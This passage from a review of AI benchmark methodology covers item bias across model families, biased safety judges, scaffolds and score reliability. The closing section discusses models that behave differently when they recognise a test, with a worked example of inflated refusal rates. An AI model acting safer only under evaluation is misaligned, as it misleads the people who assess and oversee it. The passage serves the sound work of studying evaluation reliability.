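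The low-DIF questions could also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to model family, such as separating strong models from weak ones less well. Zheng and Yang drew new random halves that matched the low-DIF half on how well they separate models too, and the excess on the four benchmarks was still between 14.2 and 24.0 points.

Comparing models within a family is a stricter check. If two Llama models from different owners are nearly tied, DIF between Llama and Qwen gives neither an advantage, so removing it should not reverse their order more often than chance. But on all four benchmarks, the low-DIF half of the questions reversed such pairs about 10 points more often than random halves did. Selecting these questions evidently also affects comparisons within a family, perhaps because it removes questions that reward particular kinds of further training, which differ between owners as well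 as between families.

Pairs from different families had an additional excess of 18.0 points on MMLU-Pro, 13.9 on MMLU, 9.3 on HellaSwag and 6.7 on BBH. Only this additional excess, 40% to 63% of the total, is good evidence of a family effect. The researchers added the comparison after their main analysis, so it deserves a little less confidence than one planned in advance.

The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability. Zheng and Yang's main method approximates the ability term with a fast matrix calculation. When they fitted that term directly to the answers, the excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH. They did not repeat the within-family comparison with the direct fit. If pairs from the same family still had an excess of about 10 points, no family-specific effect would remain on these two benchmarks. The evidence is firmer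 for MMLU-Pro, where the excess was 23.1 points even with the direct fit.

### Family differences without a change in ranking

WinoGrande's questions may still work differently across families, despite the null result. Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in each half of the owners, then compared the fifth of the questions with the most DIF in each half. On WinoGrande, 38.5% of the questions in one set were also in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This overlap is as high as on MMLU, where near ties reversed much more often than chance would predict.

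WinoGrande therefore has repeatable DIF that does not noticeably change the order of near-tied models. The differences may largely cancel, with some questions favouring Llama and others Qwen. The benchmark is also short, so random variation may hide a small effect. The result isn't entirely stable, since an excess of 6.4 points appeared when the researchers left out the Mistral models. The other four benchmarks still showed a clear excess when the researchers left out any one family or kept only one model per owner in each family.

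No family consistently scored higher on the low-DIF questions. The average score of one set of Gemma models rose by 2.0 points on MMLU and fell by 0.5 points on HellaSwag, so an evaluator could not correct for family by adding the same number of points to Gemma's score on every benchmark.

Zheng and Yang also looked for an explanation in the content of the questions. They paired 250 high-DIF questions with 250 others of similar difficulty and topic, and had two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, label the content of all 500 without being shown which were high-DIF. None of the ten yes/no features they had specified in advance, such as whether a question involves space or time, was reliably more common in the high-DIF questions. The cause therefore remains unknown, much as test developers in Angoff's time could not explain many of their large DIF values. Human experts did not check the labels,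 and the ten features were broad, so they could have missed a more specific one.

All the study's answers come from a single collection, and MMLU-Pro shares content with MMLU, so the four positive results are not four independent confirmations. The researchers do not claim that the low-DIF half is a better test, since a question with DIF may still measure a skill that users want.

### Similar totals from different answers

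A close look at individual models shows one way in which nearly tied scores can come apart. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH questions. They used a latent space model, which places every language model and every question on a two-dimensional map:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness of the question − distance on the map

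If two models have the same ability, the one closer to a question is more likely to answer it correctly. Questions are close together when the same models tend to do unexpectedly well on them.

On several BBH tasks, questions clustered by their correct answer. The task "Web of Lies" asks whether a person in a short puzzle is telling the truth. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their scores of 48.8% and 51.2% are close, but each is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. A third model answered most questions of both kinds correctly.

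Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse depending on what the correct answer was. They illustrate its effect with a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model and a larger model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. The two got 3,253 and 3,239 questions right, but Phi got 1,086 questions right that DeepSeek missed, and DeepSeek got 1,072 right that Phi missed. With the new term included in their scores, Phi ranked 396th and DeepSeek 344th. With it left out of the scores, Phi fell to 814th and DeepSeek rose to 97th.

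These two are extreme cases. The median model moved 61 places out of 1,348 when the researchers excluded the term. The comparison is between individual models, so it does not show that models in the same family share such tendencies. The tendencies would cause family DIF if a developer's training method, or a base model used by several owners, gave many models the same answering habit.

The way an evaluator scores answers also affects these patterns. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same but scored answers in two ways, comparing the probabilities the model gave either to the labels, such as "A" or "B", or to the full text of each option. Questions clustered more strongly by correct answer when the evaluator scored labels.

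Removing the models' estimated label tendencies made the two methods agree less. Among 17 of the models, the rank correlation between label scoring and a version of text scoring without labels fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after the adjustment. The text-based ranking may not be the correct one, but the result is a reason not to assume that a statistical correction makes scores fairer.

### Comparisons across generations

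Two student reports from a 2026 Stanford University course, neither peer reviewed, address related questions. According to Zheng and Yang, Yiqing Liu found that selecting BBH questions by their DIF changed the gap between Llama and Qwen models that were not used in the selection. This agrees with Zheng and Yang's own results, but Liu did not compare the selected questions with random sets of the same size and difficulty, so some of the change could be noise. Keao Xu used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, to study whether question parameters such as difficulty stay stable across model generations and architectures. Xu did not check the results on held-out models.

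Tests closer to safety give better evidence that results change between generations. *The Moving Target* compared three successive generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma chat models on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. It used three prompt templates for each benchmark, giving 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored answers. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by clearly more than chance would explain, and this held under stricter scoring.

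These changes may be impact rather than DIF, but they limit what a buyer can infer from a model's family. A score for last year's Qwen model is a poor substitute for testing this year's, even if the benchmark measures the same trait in both.

### The same questions in another language

Translation offers a more controlled test of whether items keep their properties, because the same models can answer in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares items across languages rather than model families. The researchers tested about 100 models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the selection from Global MMLU has 400 exam questions in seven languages.

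The researchers estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. The quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages served as anchors, and the researchers tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions showed significant DIF, with rates from 34% to 63% depending on the language. The average for MMLU was 31.8%, with rates from 21% to 69%. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The MGSM average excludes the anchors, which were the most stable questions by design. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share of all 250 problems would be about 36%.

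These differences were large. For a question that a model would have a 50% chance of answering correctly, the average shift was about 22 percentage points across both benchmarks, and about 38 points among the flagged questions. Even arithmetic problems, which should have the same solution in any language, changed in relative difficulty.

Model rankings transferred between languages much better than the individual questions did. Dhar and colleagues picked the most informative half of the questions in one language and used it to rank models in another, holding out a fifth of the models for testing. On MGSM, the typical rank correlation with the full benchmark was about 0.95. But within a single language, choosing MGSM questions at random worked about as well, so the high correlation mostly reflects how easy it is to rank models on mathematics.

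On MMLU, the choice of statistical model mattered more. The correlation between languages was 0.88 with the one-parameter model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. Questions that discriminated well between AI models in one language often did not in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar loss of discrimination on safety benchmarks between two random halves of their pool. A more detailed statistical model can therefore fit the calibration data better but transfer worse.

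### Questionnaires written for people

Some researchers give language models psychological questionnaires and report the results as the model's personality or values. Psychologists validated these questionnaires on people, so using them on models assumes a much bigger transfer than from Llama to Qwen.

The most direct test of this assumption for socially harmful attitudes is *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 13 openly available models three established questionnaires, one each on sexism, racism and moral values. The models rated statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men" on a numbered scale. The researchers ran every test five times and also collected answers from 150 people in the United States.

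The researchers first checked whether the models answered consistently. When they reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as people did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test. A model that tends to choose the first option will agree with any statement when the scale starts with "strongly agree" and disagree with it when the scale starts with "strongly disagree".

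Jung and colleagues then compared the questionnaire scores with the models' behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for male and female job candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires measured the same attributes as they do in people, models with higher sexism scores should have used more sexist language in the letters. They found no such agreement for any of the three tests. For sexism and racism, they report that models with better scores tended to behave worse, and that these correlations were strong.

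The scores did correlate with one another roughly as psychological theory predicts. Racism scores, for example, correlated with sexism scores. An evaluator who checked only these correlations would have concluded that the tests worked. One explanation is that developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements. This training would lower all such scores together but have less effect on the subtler choices models make in a letter.

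Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. At that size, a correlation must be above about 0.55 or below about -0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, and that threshold assumes the models are independent. Eleven of the 13 come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so differences between those three developers could produce much of the pattern. The scores' lack of agreement with behaviour is still a good reason not to rely on them, but the reversed correlation needs to be confirmed on more families.

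Other researchers have examined whether personality questionnaires have the same structure in models as in people. People who say they enjoy parties usually also say they like meeting strangers, so these items belong to one trait, extraversion. Jung and colleagues report that Sühr and co-authors (2024) and Peereboom and co-authors (2025) applied factor analysis to models' answers on several personality tests. In each case, the items grouped in arbitrary ways that did not match the human traits. A test whose items don't group as they do in people fails even configural invariance, so a model's "extraversion" score has no clear meaning.

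Earlier results were more mixed. In 2023 Serapio-García and co-authors judged a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models, but they created their sample by asking each model to play many different people. The answers may reflect what the model has learned about human personalities rather than any trait of its own. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual and left out factor analysis because nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be.

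Models playing a role don't reliably reproduce human answers either. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference abstract, had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answer the depression questionnaire with the crying item while posing as people of different backgrounds. Some items did work differently for simulated men and women, but not in the pattern found in real people, so simulated respondents would be an unreliable way to find the items that need attention.

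Exam scores used to measure ability raise the same issue. Zheng and Yang cite a 2026 study by Zeinfeld and co-authors that uses DIF analysis to find questions that work differently for people and chatbots. It compared students with six versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, and subject experts examined the flagged questions. A question may be harder or easier for students than for a chatbot with the same total score, so a total that indicates a good grasp of chemistry in a student may not indicate the same in a chatbot.

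### What carries over to safety scores

The finding about near ties probably applies to safety benchmarks too, and may matter more there because they tend to be shorter. One percentage point is about 120 questions on MMLU-Pro but four prompts on the 398 usable items of HarmBench. On WinoGrande, where one point is about 13 questions, splitting the questions randomly into halves was enough to reverse the order in a third of near ties. A one-point lead on HarmBench would therefore be unreliable even if every prompt worked the same way in every model family.

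When a grade has a strict threshold, a difference too small to matter in a ranking of widely spaced models can decide whether a model passes. AILuminate's top grade, for example, allows only 12 violations. If ten prompts caused one developer's models to fail for reasons unrelated to safety, their violation rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, but that could still keep a model from the top grade.

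It is harder to say whether safety items have family effects as repeatable as those on ability items. Each family in the study by Zheng and Yang contains models from many owners, so the effects they found must come largely from the shared base model and survive further training. But developers add much of a model's refusal behaviour in the later stages of training, and some owners deliberately remove it. Two Llama models from different owners may therefore be more alike in which history questions they answer correctly than in which requests they refuse. The same analysis could not separate family effects from owner effects for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main models have a single owner.

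Answering habits are an even greater problem for benchmarks that contain only harmful requests. Luo and colleagues could detect a preference for "Yes" because the correct answer to some BBH questions is "No". On HarmBench, declining is the right response to every direct request, so a model that can identify harmful requests gets the same score as one that declines almost everything. Evaluators cannot distinguish these models using those answers alone, so they also need a separate score on harmless requests, such as those in OR-Bench-Hard.

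The questionnaire results carry over least directly to safety testing. HarmBench records what a model does when asked for something harmful, whereas a questionnaire records what it says about itself or other people. The failure Jung and colleagues found is therefore more relevant to evaluations that ask a model about its values or how it would act in a hypothetical situation. A refusal benchmark measures something closer to the behaviour of interest, though a model that declines a plainly worded test prompt may still comply when a user spreads the same request over several messages.

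## Can the judge or the test conditions favour one family?

The methods described so far all treat the passes and failures in a response matrix as correct. On most safety benchmarks, however, a judge decides what counts as a pass. If the judge is too lenient towards one developer's models on every prompt, the matrix looks the same as if those models were safer. Test conditions can mislead in a similar way, for example when software around a model changes the question before the model receives it.

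### A judge that is accurate on only one family

A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. Suppose 10% of each family's answers are unsafe, and the judge's specificity is 95% for both families, but its sensitivity is 90% for family A and 60% for family B. With 1,000 answers from each family, the results are as follows.

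| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge flags | 90 | 60 |
| Safe answers that the judge wrongly flags | 45 | 45 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Share of all labels that are correct | 94.5% | 91.5% |

Family B looks three percentage points safer, although the two families are equally safe. An evaluator could easily miss the problem because getting 91.5% of labels right overall (last row) looks respectable. Most answers are safe, so this figure mainly reflects how the judge handles safe answers.

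A very crude judge could produce these numbers, such as one that labels an answer safe whenever it contains an apology. Suppose 95% of safe answers in both families contain one. So do 10% of unsafe answers in family A and 40% in family B, because family B's models often apologise and then help anyway. Someone who checked this judge only on family A would wrongly conclude that it detects harm.

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the reported rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

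true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For family A, this gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. For family B, it gives 0.055 / 0.55, also 10%.

The correction works only with each family's own figures. If the evaluator measured sensitivity on family A and assumed the same value for family B, B's corrected rate would be 0.055 / 0.85, or 6.5%. The false gap between the families would then be 3.5 points, larger than the uncorrected gap.

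The formula also magnifies errors. Dividing by 0.55 turns a one-point error in family B's reported rate into a 1.8-point error. The correction is of little use for a benchmark with a very strict threshold, such as the 0.1% violation rate that AILuminate requires for its top grade, unless the evaluator knows the specificity extremely well. A one-point error in the specificity estimate moves the corrected rate by more than one point, over ten times the threshold.

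### Apologies and warnings

Real judges do respond to apologies. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models from five families as safety judges, using answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Each judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only by an apologetic refusal added at the start, so it should have called the pair a tie.

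In a more realistic test, they showed the judges pairs of answers from two different models and measured how often each model won. They then added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured the change. The table gives the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Change in win rate from adding apologies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 points |
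| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | 39% | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The net preference is the percentage of pairs in which the judge called the copy safer, minus the percentage in which it called the original safer. The effects are smaller in the second test, probably because the two answers differ in content, which gives the judge more to compare. But a shift of 15 points could decide which of two models looks safer. Command R's preference shifted in the opposite direction, so changing the judge could change which family benefits.

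Length mattered much less than the apology. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made answers longer without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. The order of the two answers had an effect of up to 29 points, but an evaluator can cancel this out by showing every pair in both orders. The evaluator has no equally simple way to correct for a phrase that one developer's models use more than another's.

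These figures don't carry over directly to a benchmark such as HELM Safety, because its judges, one of which is GPT-4o, grade one answer at a time rather than choosing between two. The added apology was also artificial, and all the judges tested date from 2023 or 2024. More generally, judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to such phrases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe answers in a labelled sample contain an apology, high agreement cannot show whether the judge recognises safety or just the apology. A carefully chosen panel of judges did better than single judges but remained sensitive to the added phrases.

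Government institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). They used a judge from a third model family to avoid favouritism, and people also labelled the answers. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

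The judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that the judge accepted encouragement of wrongdoing as long as the answer gave no detailed steps.

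If one developer's models tend to warn and then comply, a judge like this one will miss more of their unsafe answers, as it did for family B in the example. The exercise does not show whether this happened, because the network reports its main disagreement rates by language, not by model. But the disagreement was large enough that it could affect a comparison of the two models. Human reviewers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, a gap of 11.4 points. In Japanese, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 11.4% of answers. Some of the disagreement may be human error, since most languages had only a few reviewers.

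### Do judges prefer their own family?

A judge may also favour answers from its own developer's models. This is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own family high scores may simply be right that those answers are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations by using human ratings as a measure of quality. In simplified form, their regression is:

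judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family-bias term only when another model from the judge's family did. In one of the paper's illustrations, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. The judge then gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if another developer's model wrote it, and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

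The researchers had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and then judge one another's answers. Three people rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families than the human ratings justified, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The result held when the researchers adjusted for length and when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges outside the family.

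The effects were small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of 0.02 was enough to change the order of two leading models. The evidence for safety testing is indirect, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out prompts that might lead to harmful answers. Their method also assumes that, apart from this bias, judges and people favour the same style. If GPT judges favour a style that GPT models share but people value less, the regression will count this as bias. This hardly matters for comparing families, since the judge's scores would be too high for GPT models either way.

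Using two judges helps, but how much depends on how their grades are combined. In the HarmBench audit, Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave it a perfect grade. This rule protects against undeserved passes better than against undeserved failures. If GPT-4o graded an OpenAI model too generously, the Llama judge could still fail the answer, but if GPT-4o graded an Anthropic model too harshly, its grade alone could fail the answer.

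### The same answers under three judges

A study of guardrails across languages by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence on safety. It covers 61 configurations of 16 models from five families, with most models run at four settings that control how random the answers are. GPT-5.2 judged all the answers, including those from models in its own family.

To check whether the choice of judge mattered, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also judge 9,450 answers from three models. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge rated unsafe. GPT-5.2 has two columns because its figures differ slightly between the two comparisons.

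| Model tested | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.09 | 27.03 | 28.82 | 32.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.45 | 7.77 | 6.60 | 9.74 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 2.79 | 1.95 | 2.84 | 3.60 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between the models' failure rates depended on the judge. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-4o mini failed about 2.3 times as often as DeepSeek, but with Gemini as the judge, it failed 4.0 times as often.

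The two outside judges, Gemini and Claude, found about 20% and almost 50% more failures in GPT-4o mini, respectively, than GPT-5.2 did as judge. For both, the percentage increase was larger for GPT-4o mini than for the other two models. A preference in GPT-5.2 for its own family would produce this pattern. But one model per family is too few to establish such a preference, and the comparison alone cannot show which judge is right.

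Human labels could settle that, but the study has them for only some of the families. Two of the researchers labelled 300 answers, 100 each from a GPT, a DeepSeek and a Grok model. Their safety labels matched GPT-5.2's on 93.2% and 96.6% of the answers. They labelled no answers from Claude or Gemini, although those families account for 29 of the 61 configurations.

These agreement rates also combine the three families. The judge in the worked example had a sensitivity of 90% for one family and 60% for the other, yet it would still label 93% of a sample drawn equally from both correctly. An agreement rate that high is therefore possible even when the judge's sensitivity differs greatly between families. Reporting a separate rate for each family would help only if the sample contained enough unsafe answers from each, and 100 random answers from a model that fails 3% of the time would contain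 about three.

### Language effects and a held-out family

The prompt's language changed the comparison between families more than the judge did. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. These are exceptions to the common assumption that models are least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese. GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English than in other languages. An English benchmark therefore favours GPT and Claude over Grok and DeepSeek, compared with a benchmark that covers all ten languages.

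Grok probably didn't look safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the prompts. The researchers found signs of misunderstanding in only 2.2% of answers, and excluding these changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language than expected, although a few prompts had lost their meaning. In one translation, for example, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car".

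Zhang and colleagues also ran a held-out-family test, so at least one such test exists for a benchmark of harmful requests. They fitted their statistical model to four families and used it to predict which answers from the fifth would be safe. For comparison, they predicted the safety of randomly chosen answers from families already in the data. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which here is the chance that the method rates a safe answer as more likely to be safe than an unsafe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

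| Method of prediction | Random answers held out | Whole family held out |
|---|---|---|
| Full IRT model | 0.939 | 0.834 |
| Best simpler method | 0.894 | 0.863 |

The IRT model was clearly the best method when the test answers came from familiar families, but it lost this advantage on a new family. The best simpler method on the new family was to look up how often the other families' models had passed the same prompt in the same language. This supports the concern that random splits make a calibration look more transferable than it is.

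The result is also mildly encouraging, since 0.863 is well above chance and means that prompts that were hard for four families tended to be hard for the fifth. However, as with the depression screen, the area under the curve reflects only how prompts are ranked, so a method could score well while predicting a failure rate of 5% for a family that failed 15% of the time. GPT-5.2 judged every answer, so the test would not reveal a judging error that affected all families.

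### The gap between Qwen and Gemma

The Norwegian study *When No Benchmark Exists* shows that scores can differ widely between families even with the same judge, and why a careful evaluator might still not call one family safer. It uses three language models. An auditor plays the user over several turns, the target model responds, and the judge rates the conversation from 0 (critical failure) to 4 (safe response). Multiplying the average rating by 25 gives a score from 0 to 100.

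To check that the score responds to safety, the researchers compared ordinary Qwen3.5 models with "abliterated" copies, which had their tendency to refuse disabled. The ordinary model scored higher in nearly every comparison. With the most reliable judges and auditors, the area under the curve was between 0.89 and 1.00. Averaging repeated runs made the scores steadier. For the ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was within a point of it.

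Severity ratings depended heavily on the judge. Of the conversations GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity, the smallest judge rated 44% low in severity or safe. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it rated the same conversations again.

The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each of the three models. They used partial eta-squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. This is good evidence that the scores mainly reflect the target. But the calculation adds the three effects together, so it has no term for a judge that is lenient towards particular targets. The researchers also validated the method on only one family, because all the targets, auditors and judges in this part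 of the study were Qwen models.

They compared Qwen with Gemma separately, using seven sets of scenarios and the same Qwen judge throughout. The table gives the average scores for the smallest and largest sizes that both families share.

| Model | Four Norwegian sets | Three English sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 23 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 60 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44 | 22 |

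At the larger size, Qwen led by 16 points on the Norwegian sets and by 62 on the English ones. On an English set that tests how well a model follows its system prompt (the text an operator uses to configure it), Qwen led by 76 points.

The judge was a compressed version of Qwen3.5 35B, one of the models under test, so family preference could account for part of the gap. But a preference that added the same number of points in both languages could not explain why the lead was 46 points larger in English. Either the judge favoured Qwen much more in English than in Norwegian, or the models really do behave differently. Having a judge from a third family rate the same conversations would help to decide between these explanations.

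The researchers refuse to conclude that Qwen is safer than Gemma, because a different judge or set of scenarios would change the scores. They treat a test with any part replaced as a new instrument, and they limit comparisons between models to scores on a given instrument.

A buyer whose needs match the English scenarios would have good reason to take the 62-point gap seriously. But the researchers had shown only that the score responds to refusal in Qwen models, and the judge was also a Qwen model. Their comparison of Gemma with Borealis, a set of Norwegian models they treat as part of the Gemma family, is more reliable because the judge, again a Qwen model, came from outside that family. Borealis scored between 6.0 and 14.2 points higher than Gemma at the three larger sizes.

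### Scaffolds and answer formats

Even a perfect judge can only label the answers that the test produces. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested how much those answers depend on the scaffold, the software around a model. It ran six models, each from a different developer, on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which produced 62,808 scored observations. The researchers registered their predictions and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

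One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and sends them to separate model calls. An accompanying post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports how often two of the models gave non-sycophantic answers.

| Model | Run directly | Inside map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
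| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

Claude's lead shrank from 38 points to 2.4. Each of the three scaffolds raised the six-model average by 2.1 to 2.5 points, so someone looking only at the average would have concluded that scaffolding helps slightly.

On the benchmarks where map-reduce lowered safety, much of the loss came from a change in question format. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but when map-reduce split up a task, it almost always dropped the answer options, so the model received an open-ended question. A version of the scaffold that kept the options avoided 40% to 89% of the loss.

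Changing the format can also remove most of the differences between developers. Across five of the models, 83.0% of answers to multiple-choice BBQ questions on social bias were safe, and the best and worst models were 8.4 points apart. When the same questions were open-ended, 99.2% of answers were safe and the gap was less than 2.5 points. The post argues that lenient scoring of open answers cannot explain this, because scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 9.2 points with the same change. That rules out leniency on every subject, but the scoring could still be more lenient on questions about bias. Either way, a developer's lead on multiple-choice BBQ is weak evidence of how its models answer open questions.

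The wording of instructions affected some models much more than others. Telling the models to check their answers for bias lowered BBQ scores by 2.3 points for Claude Opus and 22.0 points for Mistral, apparently because the models reconsidered answers that were already right.

The test software was built with Claude Opus 4.6, which then got the highest safety scores. The post acknowledges that this use of Claude could have favoured it, but the main conclusions held without Claude's results. A more basic limitation is that the study includes only one model from each developer, so it shows that models respond differently to the same scaffold, but not whether models from one developer respond alike.

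Test conditions can also differ unintentionally between evaluators. The post describes an exercise in which US, UK and Singaporean institutes gave the same mathematics test to the same model and got different results. They traced the differences to how their software read the answers and to its limits on answer length. A buyer comparing safety scores that two developers measured themselves could mistake differences in test conditions for differences between the models.

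### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as the test-taker, the items and the conditions. It also estimates how much comes from interactions between these sources, as when a condition raises one test-taker's score and lowers another's.

The four sycophancy percentages, for example, average 30.5. Claude averages 40.6 and Llama 20.4, so the effect of the model is 10.1 points above or below the overall average. The average is 30.0 when the models are run directly and 31.0 with the scaffold, so the effect of the condition is only 0.5 points. If these were the only effects, Claude would score 30.5 + 10.1 − 0.5 = 40.1 when run directly. It actually scores 49.0, and the remaining 8.9 points are the interaction, which is the same size in the other three cells. The interaction is almost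 as large as the effect of the model and far larger than the average effect of the scaffold.

With many models and conditions, an analyst can estimate the variance of each of these effects and calculate a generalizability coefficient. If only the conditions vary, the formula is:

G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of conditions)

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means the models would keep much the same order under other conditions of the same kind. If the model variance is 100 and the interaction variance is 80, testing under one condition gives 100 / 180, or 0.56. Averaging over four conditions reduces the interaction variance to 20, which gives 100 / 120, or 0.83. When benchmarks also vary, the formula includes their interaction with the models in the same way.

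*Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated the coefficient at 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879) for a single safety score that combines its four benchmarks and four ways of running the models. The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the variance, so the models' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. With 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models, the estimated coefficient would rise to only 0.51.

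The researchers say the data don't support using a combined score from these benchmarks to decide which model to deploy, but that they cannot prove its reliability is zero. The coefficient of 0.000 given in the post is based on only five models, because one result for Gemini was missing, and the interval is so wide that the combined score could be worthless or quite reliable. This evidence is too weak to support the post's conclusion that no combined score from these benchmarks is reliable.

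To study families, an analyst would divide the model effect into a part that a developer's models share and a part specific to each model, and do the same for the interactions. For example, there is a family-by-condition interaction if a scaffold lowers the scores of both of developer A's models by 10 points and has no effect on developer B's two models. If the scaffold instead lowers the score of one model from each developer by 20 points and leaves the other two unchanged, the average difference between the developers stays the same, and the interaction is specific to the models.

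Adding more models from each family averages out the second kind of interaction but not the first, which requires the evaluator to test under more conditions or report each condition separately. The same reasoning applies to items and judges. Family-by-item variance reflects the differences that DIF analysis is used to find in individual prompts. Family-by-judge variance shows whether changing the judge would favour a different developer. Estimating any of these requires several models per family, which the scaffolding study does not have.

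### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This affects a comparison if some families recognise tests more often, or change their behaviour more when they do.

Suppose that models from two families both refuse 80% of harmful requests in ordinary use and 95% when they recognise a test. If family A recognises 80% of the test prompts, its measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. If family B recognises only 20%, its rate is 83%. Even if the judge labels every answer correctly, family A appears safer by nine percentage points, although both families refuse equally often in ordinary use.

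*When No Benchmark Exists* cites a 2025 paper by Needham and co-authors, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Petri 2.0, a testing tool from Anthropic, includes measures to reduce such test recognition. The Norwegian researchers switched these measures off when they tried Petri, and their own tool has none. They describe test recognition as a concern for the most advanced models and leave open whether it matters for the smaller ones they tested.

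Models can recognise tests, but families may not differ in how often they do so, and recognition may not change their answers. An evaluator could examine both by writing each request in two versions, one like a test and one like an ordinary conversation, and comparing how much the refusal rate changes in each family. If it changes by the same amount in every family, the scores overstate how safe the models are in use, but the differences between families are still correct.

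## Do model families meet the assumptions of these tests?

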